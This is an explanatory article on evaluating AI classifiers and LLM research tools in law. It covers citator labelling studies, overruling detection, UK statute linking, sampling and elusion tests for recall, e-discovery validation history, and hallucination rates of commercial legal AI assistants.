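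Some of the errors were debatable. In one case, a court said that an earlier rule led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. Gemini labelled this as criticism, while the reference answer was that the court had declined to follow the precedent, and both labels are accurate. In a clearer error, the model concluded that a court had narrowed *Kail v. Heckler* when it had only corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of the case.

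### Weighing errors by severity

Accuracy treats all wrong labels alike, although calling an overruled case neutral is much worse than confusing two kinds of criticism. Demir and Canbaz therefore gave each broad label a severity from 1 to 5, shown in the table, and measured how far the predictions were from the correct answers. They describe the measure in words and print no formula, but it amounts to this:

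average severity error = (1 / N) × Σ |severity of predicted label − severity of correct label|

N is the number of relationships, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Suppose two classifiers each label ten citations and get eight right. Classifier A's two mistakes are overruled cases that it called neutral. Each is off by |1 − 5| = 4, so A's average severity error is (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8. Classifier B's two mistakes are criticised cases that it called distinguished. Each is off by |3 − 4| = 1, so B's average severity error is (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2. Both classifiers are 80% accurate, but a lawyer would be much safer with B.

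Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest severity error on the broad labels, 0.39. Its 50 wrong answers were off by almost two steps on average, so its typical mistake was not a near miss. The models also rank differently by severity error than by accuracy. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate on the detailed labels, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smaller severity error, 0.38 against 0.43.

The measure does not account for the direction of an error, which is a weakness for this use. A neutral citation labelled "invalidated" scores 4, the same as an overruled case labelled "neutral", even though the second mistake could lose a client the case and the first only adds to a lawyer's reading. An evaluator could count an error double when the predicted label is too mild, or report the recall for invalidated precedents next to the average.

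No scoring method can make up for two gaps in the data. The set includes only relationships that at least one citator had already flagged as negative, whereas most citations in ordinary decisions are neutral. Even a low rate of false alarms on neutral citations would give a lawyer a great many needless flags, and the set's ten neutral examples are too few to estimate that rate. The set also has no overrulings that all three citators missed, which are the ones a lawyer would most want a new tool to catch.

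The models may also have had an easier task than an editor. Demir and Canbaz say in describing the experiment that they gave each model only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, but in their section on limitations they say that they supplied the full text. If the models did see only the selected paragraphs, the test did not measure whether they could find the passage that matters, which Demir and Canbaz say is sometimes in a footnote. It would also be wrong to conclude from GPT-5-mini's 67.7% and Shepard's failure rate of 33% that the two performed equally well, because Hellyer counted relationships that Shepard's had left out altogether, while the models were given every relationship.

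### Finding the overruled case in a long opinion

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models that did have to search a whole decision. It used 236 US Supreme Court decisions that overruled at least one earlier case, taken from a list that the Congressional Research Service maintains. The list includes only cases that a majority of the court explicitly said it was overruling. The median decision had about 17,600 words, and the models received the full text, including dissents.

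They set three tasks:

- **Naming.** Which case or cases did this decision overrule?
- **Confirming.** Did this decision overrule that earlier case? The right answer was always "true".
- **Rejecting.** Did the earlier case overrule the later one? The right answer was always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

| Model | Naming | Confirming | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
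| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

The models made several kinds of naming errors. Sometimes an answer was incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and one answer named only one of them, which would leave a lawyer thinking that the other still stood. Sometimes a model named a case that the court had cited but not overruled. *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled an 1896 case, but one model named a 1905 case instead. Another answer for *Garland* was *Miles v. Graham*, which does not appear in the opinion and was decided in 1925, eleven years after *Garland*.

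GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed on about a quarter of the naming questions, but they answered very differently when asked to confirm an overruling. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly answered "false" about five times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times and wrongly answered "false" 55 times, although the text it was given contained the answer. GPT-5 scored better, but Gemini's mistakes were safer because a lawyer is more likely to read the decision after getting "unknown" than after getting "false".

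The scores only partly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on simple shortcuts. Their evidence is that the models reject impossible dates almost perfectly but struggle with real overrulings. A model that always answered "false" would score 100% on rejecting and 0% on confirming, and Qwen3 came close to this. But Qwen3 was also among the top three models on a leading test of long documents, so its 2% score on naming overruled cases may reflect a problem with the set-up as well as poor reading. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case 73% of the time but, when given the name, confirmed it only 42% of the time. The wording of the question and the option of answering "unknown" probably explain some of that gap.

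The models did worse on older opinions. GPT-5 named the right case for 82% of decisions from 1954 onwards, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of those before 1882. The earliest group had only 17 decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues think the models were trained mostly on modern legal writing.

The confirming task had no pairs in which the later decision cited the earlier one without overruling it, so it does not measure false alarms. The study also did not include decisions that the court undermined without saying so. The models tested date from mid-2025, and current ones would very likely score higher on explicit overrulings.

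### Citators built on language models

Filevine began promoting its own citator in September 2026. According to Legal Tech Monitor, the user highlights a passage in a decision instead of looking up the whole case. The program follows the citations from that case and separately searches for decisions with similar reasoning. It passes likely conflicts to LLMs, which describe each one and rate its severity.

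The similarity search lets the program find a decision that contradicts an earlier one without citing it, a conflict that citators that start from citations cannot detect. Filevine says its tool caught all 14 such conflicts in a test, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. However, the company ran the test itself and used only cases the older citators are not designed to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools perform in everyday use. In another of Filevine's tests, its tool found about 94% of the overrulings on which Westlaw and Lexis agreed, according to TechBuzz News (2026), though those overrulings are likely to be the clearest ones.

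A lawyer who checks only one highlighted passage of a long decision may not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another point. Filevine's staff confirmed this to Legal Tech Monitor and suggested highlighting the full decision, but they had not tested whether that works.

Newer models still have trouble with the close reading this work requires. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model set-ups on a related task, judging whether a cited case supports the statement a lawyer or judge cites it for. Verma works at Bloomberg, which owns BCite. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models noticed at least 93% of the time. When only the page number changed, so that the citation pointed to a different part of the same case, they noticed 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions. They tended to accept any page on the right topic. The models that caught more errors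 often rejected more correct citations. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but rejected 35% of the correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and rejected only 4% of the correct citations.

A citator program faces the same difficulty when a later decision discusses an earlier one at length on several points but rejects it on one. Giving the model more documents may not solve this. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that legal LLMs often rely on misleading authorities they are given, and that larger models do so more.

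### Linking UK statutes to the decisions that apply them

Citators also cover statutes, but a list of every decision that mentions an act does not show which words the judge applied. In *Identifying How UK Legislation Is Applied in Case Law*, Kanwal, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) built a system that matches a paragraph of a judgment with the exact statutory phrase applied in it. They call this phrase-level linking.

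The UK's National Archives publishes judgments and legislation in a format that labels every paragraph and section, so a program can pick them out without guessing where each one ends. Kanwal and colleagues downloaded 25,406 decisions from 2000 to 2025 and drew a sample of 426 from 11 courts and tribunals. The sampled decisions contained 23,983 paragraphs.

The system first discards paragraphs that do not apply law to facts, such as background and procedural history. Two LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, classified each paragraph and agreed on 82% of them. A third, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the rest. After this filtering, 9,002 paragraphs remained.

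A search program then finds the two most similar sections for each paragraph, looking only in the acts that the judgment refers to. Three LLMs read each of the resulting 18,004 pairs, copy out the phrase of the statute that the judge applied, explain the match and rate their own confidence as high or low. What happens next depends on the ratings:

- If two or three models were highly confident, Claude chose the best of their phrases (10,282 pairs).
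- If only one was, the system accepted its phrase (4,389 pairs).
- If none was, the system usually dropped the pair. Where neither of a paragraph's two sections had produced a confident match, Claude tried again, which added 32 pairs.

Four law graduates checked samples of the output. They judged the phrase correct in 97.1% of the pairs that Claude had decided, 97.0% of those where only one model had been confident, and 29 of the 32 late additions. The explanations held up in 97% of the pairs that Claude had decided, but in 78% of those where only one model had been confident.

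The 97% is surprisingly high. In the French study of unnamed statutes, a stronger model was wrong about more than half of the matches that experts checked. Part of the difference may be that the UK judgments had to mention the act somewhere, which narrows the search greatly. But the UK checkers also saw the system's answer and reasoning before judging it. Each checked a different set of pairs, so how often they would have agreed is unknown.

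The UK study also seems to have used a looser idea of what it means to apply a statute. The system accepted 82% of the pairs, even though the search program supplied two sections for every paragraph whether or not both were relevant. One of the study's examples is a paragraph that begins "Miss Theis further submitted", which reports a lawyer's argument, although Kanwal and colleagues had instructed the models to leave out such summaries unless the judge analysed the argument. In another example, the court said that a man's profits from illegal dumping were irrelevant to a claim for lost rent. The system linked this to a provision on criminal profits, and the study counts it as a "negative application" of that provision. A lawyer looking for decisions that interpret the provision would probably not want this case.

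To look for missed links, the checkers read 200 of the 1,044 pairs that the system still rejected after Claude's second attempt. The system had overlooked a real application in 10.5% of them, which suggests about 110 misses among the 1,044. In most of the others, the search program had supplied the wrong section. Nobody checked the 14,981 paragraphs that the system had discarded at the start. If 5% of those applied a statute, the system would have missed about 750 more. The study therefore gives good evidence of the system's precision but little evidence of its recall.

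The system does not yet label how a judge treated a statute, as a citator does for cases. It finds the phrase that the judge applied, but does not record whether the judge read it broadly, narrowed it or held that it did not apply. Kanwal and colleagues leave this labelling for future work.

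## Measuring errors and deciding how much accuracy is enough

An accuracy figure applies only to the collection, categories and model it was measured with, and it may cover only one kind of error. Kanwal and colleagues measured their system's precision but not its recall. A court or law firm that wants to rely on a classifier has to measure both wrong and missed labels on its own documents. It can do this by labelling a sample of them, but the most obvious choice of sample is often unsuitable.

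### A test on one's own collection

A sound test has six steps.

1. Write down what people will do with the labels, and which mistake would cost them more, a missed decision or a needless one.
2. Draw a random sample from everything the tool will handle, including short, old and badly scanned documents. If some courts or categories are rare, draw from each group separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling.
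3. Have legal experts label the sample without seeing the tool's answers.
4. Report precision and recall for each category, along with the number of decisions behind each figure.
5. Set the threshold on one part of the labelled sample and measure the result on the rest.
6. Repeat the test when the law, the collection or the model changes.

To keep the labelling blind, testers can mix flagged and rejected decisions in random order and remove the tool's labels.

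The threshold is the score above which a program assigns a label. Lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision. If the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 30% of the decisions scored 0.3 really belong to the category, the best threshold depends only on the two costs:

threshold = cost of a needless flag / (cost of a needless flag + cost of a miss)

If a lawyer needs five minutes to dismiss a wrong flag and considers a missed decision as bad as four wasted hours, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 240), or about 0.02, so the program should flag any decision with more than a 2% chance of being relevant. Classifiers' scores are often poor probabilities, as the French study of unnamed statutes showed, so the tester should use labelled decisions to check how many wrong flags and missed decisions each threshold produces. A threshold will look better than it is if it is tested on the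 same decisions used to choose it, because it has been fitted to their quirks.

### How many decisions to label

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error and p is the expected share of right answers. Testers who can't estimate p use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, meaning that about 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way would give a result within the margin of the true figure. For a margin of 5 points, the formula gives a sample size of 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384.

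A small collection needs a slightly smaller sample. If n is the uncorrected sample size and N is the number of documents in the collection, the corrected size is n / (1 + (n − 1) / N). For the 3,078 British summary-judgment cases that Sargeant and colleagues classified, the formula gives 342, the number they checked. A collection of 100,000 needs 383, so among large collections, size hardly matters.

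After the check, the tester can replace the guess of 0.5 with the observed share. Sargeant and colleagues found that 298 of the 342 answers were right, or 87.1%. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.871 × 0.129 / 342), which is 3.6 points, so the true accuracy is roughly between 84% and 91%. This range accounts only for chance in sampling, not for mistakes by the person who checked the labels.

A sample large enough for an overall figure is usually far too small for single categories. A sample of 342 cases spread over 108 areas of law averages about three per area. The model found one of the three criminal fraud cases in the sample, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Three cases are too few to support Sargeant and colleagues' inference that the model would miss most of the fraud cases in the full collection. Estimating recall to within even 10 points takes about 96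 cases from the category, so a tester with many categories has to decide which ones matter.

Stratified sampling supplies enough rare cases, but the tester then has to weight each category's result by its share of the collection. Suppose a tool is 90% accurate on a category that makes up 95% of a collection and 60% accurate on one that makes up the other 5%. A tester who draws equal numbers from each and averages the results gets 75%, but the accuracy on the whole collection is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60%, or 88.5%.

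The formula also has to match the question. Kanwal and colleagues used it, with 96% confidence, to decide how many judgments their system would process. It gave 414, which they raised to 426 so that every court with at least five judgments in the collection supplied at least five. They did not use it to decide how many of the system's answers the experts would read. They set that number separately for each type of output, from all 32 late additions to 800 of the links that Claude had decided.

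### When relevant decisions are rare

Suppose that a collection holds 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are relevant to a question. A classifier has a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Rejected | 100 | 98,100 | 98,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

It gets 99,000 of the 100,000 decisions right, an accuracy of 99%. A program that flags nothing also gets 99,000 right.

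Prevalence can change precision a great deal. This classifier wrongly flags about 0.9% of irrelevant decisions. On a test set in which half the decisions were relevant, its precision would be 99%. In a collection with only 100 relevant decisions among the 100,000, it would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 900 others, so its precision would be 9%. A buyer who sees a vendor's precision figure should ask how common the category was in the test set.

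Ordinary random sampling is also inefficient when relevant decisions are rare. A random sample of 384 decisions from this collection would include only about four relevant ones, too few to estimate recall. Experts would have to label about 9,600 decisions to find 96 relevant ones.

### Estimating what the classifier missed

Checking the flagged and rejected decisions separately takes less work. Lawyers will read the 1,800 flagged decisions anyway, so they will learn that 900 of them are relevant. To estimate how many relevant decisions remain among the 98,200 rejected ones, experts can use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the rejected decisions and count the relevant ones. The share of relevant decisions in the sample is the elusion rate.

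Suppose they read 1,500 of the rejected decisions and find no relevant ones. If the true elusion rate were r, the chance of drawing 1,500 irrelevant decisions in a row would be (1 − r) to the power of 1,500. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3 / 1,500, or 0.2%. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works for any sample of reasonable size. If n items contain no misses, the true rate is at most about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. Among the 98,200 rejected decisions, a rate of at most 0.2% means up to about 196 misses, so recall is at least 900 / (900 + 196), or about 82%.

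The classifier in the example misses 100 decisions, so a sample of 1,500 would contain none of them about one time in five. If the experts found two relevant decisions instead, the best estimate would be about 131 misses and a recall of 87%. At the same confidence level, though, the tester could say only that recall was at least about 69%.

Many testers use far smaller samples. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size*, a two-part article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, criticizes practitioners for using 95% confidence and a 5-point margin whatever they are testing. In this example, those settings would give an elusion sample of about 384. If it contained no misses, up to about 770 relevant decisions could still be among those rejected, and recall could be as low as 54%. The article's second part calculates the sample size from the number of relevant documents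 found, the number rejected, the lowest acceptable recall and the expected elusion rate. To support a recall of 90% here, the experts would have to read about 2,950 rejected decisions without finding a miss. A tool with a recall of exactly 90% would normally fail that test, because a sample that size would contain about three of its misses.

The elusion rate on its own is a poor measure. In this collection, a program that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 1%. An elusion test also does not detect mistakes by the people who read the flagged decisions. If they wrongly dismissed 100 of the 900 relevant ones, the whole search would have a recall of 80%, even though the classifier's recall was 90%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends also sampling both the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected.

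### How courts came to accept sampled recall

These methods entered legal practice through lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side must hand over the documents the other side requests. This stage is called discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. A company may have to search millions of emails, and its opponent cannot directly check that the search was thorough.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, showed that lawyers can badly misjudge their own searches. The collection held nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each request. Paralegals who knew the case searched the full text, showed the results to the lawyer who had made the request, and revised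 the search until that lawyer stated in writing that it had met this standard.

Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the documents that the searches had not retrieved. The lawyers judged these without knowing that their searches had missed them. Across 40 requests, recall averaged 20% and precision 79%. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected relevant documents to be more common. Their estimates left out any relevant documents elsewhere, so true recall may have been lower than 20%.

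The lawyers had seen only the documents the searches retrieved, about four in five of which were relevant, and nothing on the screen pointed to the relevant documents the searches had missed. People outside law also overestimate how much they have found. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite an experiment in which most searchers thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

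From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the TREC Legal Track, which scored search methods against shared reference answers. Average recall for search terms was 57% in the first year, but 22% and 24% in the next two. In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, a program usually learns from reviewers' decisions on some documents how to classify the rest. Two such methods did far better in 2009 than people reading every document, but most others in the track did worse than manual review. Grossman and Cormack warn that vendors nevertheless cited the results as proof that their own, quite different products worked.

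Human review is a weak standard for measuring accuracy. Grossman and Cormack cite two studies in which reviewers found on average 59% and 50% of the relevant documents. They therefore insist on end-to-end recall, which counts the mistakes of the software and the reviewers together. If search terms catch 60% of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise 80% of those, end-to-end recall is 48%. They criticise a 2013 ruling in the *Biomet* hip-implant litigation that the process had missed a "comparatively modest number" of documents, although estimated recall was about 60% before counting reviewers' mistakes.

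A US court first approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). The court relied on the checks the party planned to carry out, and said courts could not normally approve a stopping point until someone had trained the software and verified the results. Courts in Ireland, the UK and Australia approved the technique over the next four years. Later American rulings dealt with the statistics. *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) and *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023) both discussed elusion tests as a way to check a search. In 2024, a court in the litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to set a percentage for either.

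Reviewers now use LLMs for the same work. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first commercial products kept the older procedure but replaced the training with a prompt. Human reviewers label a control set without seeing the model's answers, and the team rewrites the prompt until the model's labels match the reviewers' labels closely enough. Because the team has fitted the prompt to the control set, the match is no longer a fair test. The article recommends a separate check at the end of the review, with one random sample from the whole collection if the team has combined several methods.

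They also advise the parties to agree on what counts as finished before they start, and to weigh recall rather than aim for a fixed target. Federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, so a search that is good enough in a small contract dispute may not be in a large antitrust case. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes how its software reports recall, precision, prevalence and elusion with confidence intervals.

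Anyone testing a classifier for legal research can use the methods developed for testing searches in lawsuits. In a lawsuit, though, an opponent has every reason to challenge a weak search, and a judge can order a better one. Nobody checks a legal database on its users' behalf unless a buyer asks for accuracy figures.

### A check on Canadian refugee decisions

*Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag 2026) applies several of these checks to one collection. A Canadian law of March 2026 denies the usual hearing and appeal to people who claim refugee status more than a year after first entering the country. To find out who makes late claims, Rehaag used an LLM to label 32,462 decisions. The model recorded whether each claim was late, timely or unclear, whether it had succeeded, and whether it involved persecution over gender or sexual orientation.

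Rehaag used Qwen3.5, an open model that the lab could run on one server. To test it, Rehaag drew 600 decisions at random and had a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, label them. Rehaag refined Qwen's instructions on the first 300 and held back the other 300 as a check. The two models agreed on the outcome of the claim in 554 of 555 decisions and on its timing in 503, or 91%.

Late claims are rare, and Qwen's result for them was weaker than the 91%. Qwen found 37 of the 46 late claims that Claude found, a recall of 80%. With only 46 cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. Precision was better, since Claude agreed with 37 of the 39 claims that Qwen labelled late. Rehaag notes that these figures compare one model with another, not with human experts.

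Rehaag then read 100 other decisions in full and judged 292 of the model's 293 labels to be defensible, meaning that they were reasonable readings even if Rehaag would have chosen differently. Rehaag would have answered "unclear" for 11 decisions that the model had labelled timely. Counting those as errors would lower the score for timing from 84 out of 84 to 73 out of 84, or 87%. Rehaag also cautions that there was only one reviewer, who knew what findings to expect.

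Only eight of the 100 decisions involved late claims, so Rehaag drew 25 more from those the model had labelled late and upheld 24 of those labels. Together, the two samples give 32 defensible labels out of 33, with a confidence interval from 84% to almost 100%. This is good evidence of precision for the category the study depends on, but it does not show how many late claims the model missed. Rehaag upheld all 76 of the other timing labels in the random sample, but by the rule of three, up to 4% of the 26,397 claims that the model did not label late could still have been late. That is about 1,000 claims, compared with the 2,455 it found.

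Misses on that scale are acceptable in this study because it compares groups. Gender or sexual orientation was at issue in 41.5% of late claims and 31.1% of timely ones, and the gap would be misleading only if the model missed late claims involving these issues at a different rate from other late claims. A lawyer who needed to find every late claim could not accept the same recall.

Another check exposed a gap in the collection itself. A text filter had passed the model only those Federal Court decisions that named either of the two tribunal divisions that decide refugee claims. Rehaag read 50 of the decisions that the filter had excluded, which amounts to a small elusion test, and found a refugee case that mentioned only the tribunal as a whole. Follow-up checks suggested that the filter was missing 5% to 7% of refugee cases, nearly all from before 2017. A wider filter let in 1,995 more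 decisions, including 397 relevant ones that would otherwise never have reached the model.

### Sending doubtful items to people

A court can have the program label only the easy cases and send the rest to staff, provided the court can tell which cases are easy.

The simplest way to find likely errors is to have the model rate its confidence in each answer. In Kanwal and colleagues' study, though, the chosen phrase was right about 97% of the time whether one model or several had been highly confident, so the ratings barely helped identify which accepted phrases were wrong.

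Another way is to run two models and send their disagreements to a person. In the same study, two models agreed on 82% of the paragraphs, and Kanwal and colleagues treated these answers as reliable. That figure measures agreement, not accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of yes-or-no questions, and almost 99% of their shared answers will be right. But models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. If two models agreed on 82 paragraphs out of 100 and were both wrong on 12 of those, about 15% of their shared answers would be wrong. To find out which case applies, experts have to label a sample of the agreed answers.

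Developers can also use a model's internal activations to detect errors. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from an LLM's activations whether the LLM's answer was right. They tested it on three small open models and two tasks: predicting the results of appeals to India's Supreme Court, and predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. When the network predicted a wrong answer, the system replied "not sure".

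On the Indian appeals, one of the models was 54.8% accurate without a detector, little better than chance. With the best detector, it was 84.5% accurate on the cases it answered, but it answered only 43% of all cases. The detector blocked 85% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. A court using such a system would have to pass more than half its cases to people, which may be acceptable if people would otherwise have handled them all.

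The results on human rights cases are less impressive than the gains suggest. About 66% of the test cases were violations, so a program that always answered "violation" would have beaten all three models, which scored between 54% and 61% without a detector. Detectors also differed a great deal, and one version caught only 6% of a model's wrong answers on the Indian appeals. Training a detector takes thousands of labelled cases, which a developer could use to train an ordinary classifier instead. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest commercial models do not give.

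Whatever signal a court uses, it should test the confident answers as well as the doubtful ones, because errors in the confident answers reach users without further checks. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example marks 2,000 of its rejected decisions as doubtful, and these contain 60 of the 100 misses. Staff who read them would raise recall from 90% to 96%, finding one relevant decision for every 33 they read. If they read randomly chosen rejected decisions instead, they would find about one in every 980.

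### When to test again

Retesting is easiest after a model change. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same saved set of labelled decisions and reads every decision they label differently. This is much more sensitive than comparing accuracy figures from separate samples. With 342 decisions in each such sample and accuracy near 87%, a difference of less than about 5 points could be chance.

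Even an unchanged model may label the same decision differently on a second run. Rehaag ran 585 decisions through Qwen twice with identical settings, and the timing label matched in only 94% of them, although most changes were between "timely" and "unclear". Companies can also change a commercial model behind its interface, which is partly why Rehaag chose an open one. Buyers of commercial tools should record the version they tested and ask the vendor to announce changes.

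New kinds of documents require a fresh test sample that includes them. For instance, a court that starts to publish small-claims decisions should label some before it trusts a classifier tested on appeals. When the law changes, experts also need to revisit the reference answers. If the legislature splits an offence in two, the old labels for it become wrong, and a classifier that applies the new law correctly will be scored as making errors.

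### How much accuracy each use needs

The same classifier can be good enough for one job and dangerous in another.

| Use | Costlier mistake | Figure to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing by subject | Wrong labels that make a topic list useless | Precision for each category |
| Exhaustive search | A missed decision or statute | Lower limit on recall, from an elusion test |
| Checking a precedent | An overruled case shown as sound | Recall on overruled cases, and false alarms on ordinary citations |
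| Routing a case | A filing that staff do not redirect in time | Errors for each destination, and time to correct them |

A topic list for browsing is still useful if one decision in five does not belong on it, because readers recognise the irrelevant ones immediately. Low recall does limited harm as long as the website does not present the list as complete and users can still search the full text.

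In an exhaustive search, the 82% from the elusion test means that up to about one relevant decision in six could be missing. Blair and Maron's lawyers found only 20% of the relevant documents, so a researcher with no better method would be right to use the tool. But a lawyer who wants to tell a client that no court has ever ruled the other way needs a larger sample of the rejected decisions, and should add a second search that works differently, such as following citations.

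Checking whether a precedent is still good law demands the most accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that a tool catches at least 99% of overrulings, a tester needs about 300 known overrulings, and the tool must catch every one. The test set built on Hellyer's data has only 30 invalidated precedents, and a severity-weighted average cannot make up for so few. False alarms matter too. A lawyer who checks 200 sound citations with a tool that wrongly flags 5% of them has ten needless warnings to read.

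Routing can work with modest accuracy as long as staff redirect misplaced files, as they do at France's Cour de cassation. Their corrections also give the court new labels every day, so it can track the error rate without a separate test. If the court removed this human check, it would have to go back to sampling to measure errors, and measuring them would matter more because staff would no longer be correcting them.

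## Using the results in legal work: errors that get through and the duty to check

When the classifier at France's Cour de cassation sends an appeal to the wrong chamber, staff notice and move it. A research database has no similar check. A wrong label may pass through a search, an AI research assistant and a lawyer before it affects the client, and nobody at a later stage can see what an earlier stage left out.

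### From a missing label to a client's case

Suppose a state's highest court rules that a landlord who misses the deadline for returning a deposit must pay it back in full. Most of the judgment is about whether the tenant appealed in time, so a classifier labels it "civil procedure" and not "tenancy". A year later, another landlord who missed the deadline asks a lawyer whether she may still deduct the cost of repairs. The lawyer filters a database by "tenancy" and asks an AI research assistant that uses RAG. Its search step fetches three older decisions in which lower courts allowed the deduction, and its language model summarises them correctly.

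The lawyer then checks the answer. All three decisions exist, the quotations match, and the citator shows no warning, because the new ruling mentions none of them. The lawyer tells the landlord to keep the money, and the landlord loses in court. Every sentence in the answer has a source, but reading those sources could not have led the lawyer to the missing ruling.

Losses compound from one stage to the next. In Hariri and Ho's test of ordinary RAG, the model cited the right provision 73% of the time. If a topic filter had removed one in ten relevant provisions beforehand, that figure would have dropped to about 66%.

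### Four ways an answer can be wrong

An answer can mislead a lawyer even if the model invented nothing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists common errors and what catches each one. Hicks writes for Free Law Project, the American non-profit behind CourtListener. The table below uses a slightly different list, and its Lexis and Westlaw examples come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024), a Stanford University study.

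| Failure | Example | Does a quick look-up catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up | Yes. The citation leads nowhere, or to a different case |
| Real authority misdescribed | Westlaw's AI tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States* | No. Someone has to read the decision |
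| Authority no longer valid | Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it | Sometimes. A citator warns only about the case the lawyer looks up |
| Relevant authority omitted | The ruling on deposits described above | No. There is nothing to look up |

Looking up a cited case can falsely reassure a lawyer. In a trial run before the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision with a positive citator symbol. But the answer relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older case that the Supreme Court had since overturned.

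Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool withheld citations to cases with a red flag. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed the citations they needed to check the statements most likely to be false.

### The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw tools

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial research assistants and to GPT-4, which had to answer from memory. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. "Hallucination" usually means false output from a language model, but the companies used the word in different ways, sometimes only for invented cases.

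The researchers registered their questions with an outside organisation before running them, so that they could not pick the ones that produced bad answers. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for blocking the sunlight to someone's solar panels.

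Legal experts scored each answer by hand. They counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no sources for its main points. To test the scoring, another expert labelled 48 answers without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

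| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. A low hallucination rate can make a tool look safer than it is if the tool fails to answer many questions properly. Judged by that rate, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles written by the publisher's own lawyers, looks as safe as Lexis+ AI. It looks less safe in the last column, calculated from the others, which excludes questions a tool did not properly answer.

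The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's errors. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept with a similar name. In Westlaw's tool, 61% of the errors involved faulty reasoning about documents that often seemed relevant. For example, its output stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do.

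These rates are out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. No independent team appears to have repeated the test on the newer products.

### The Vals AI comparison with lawyers

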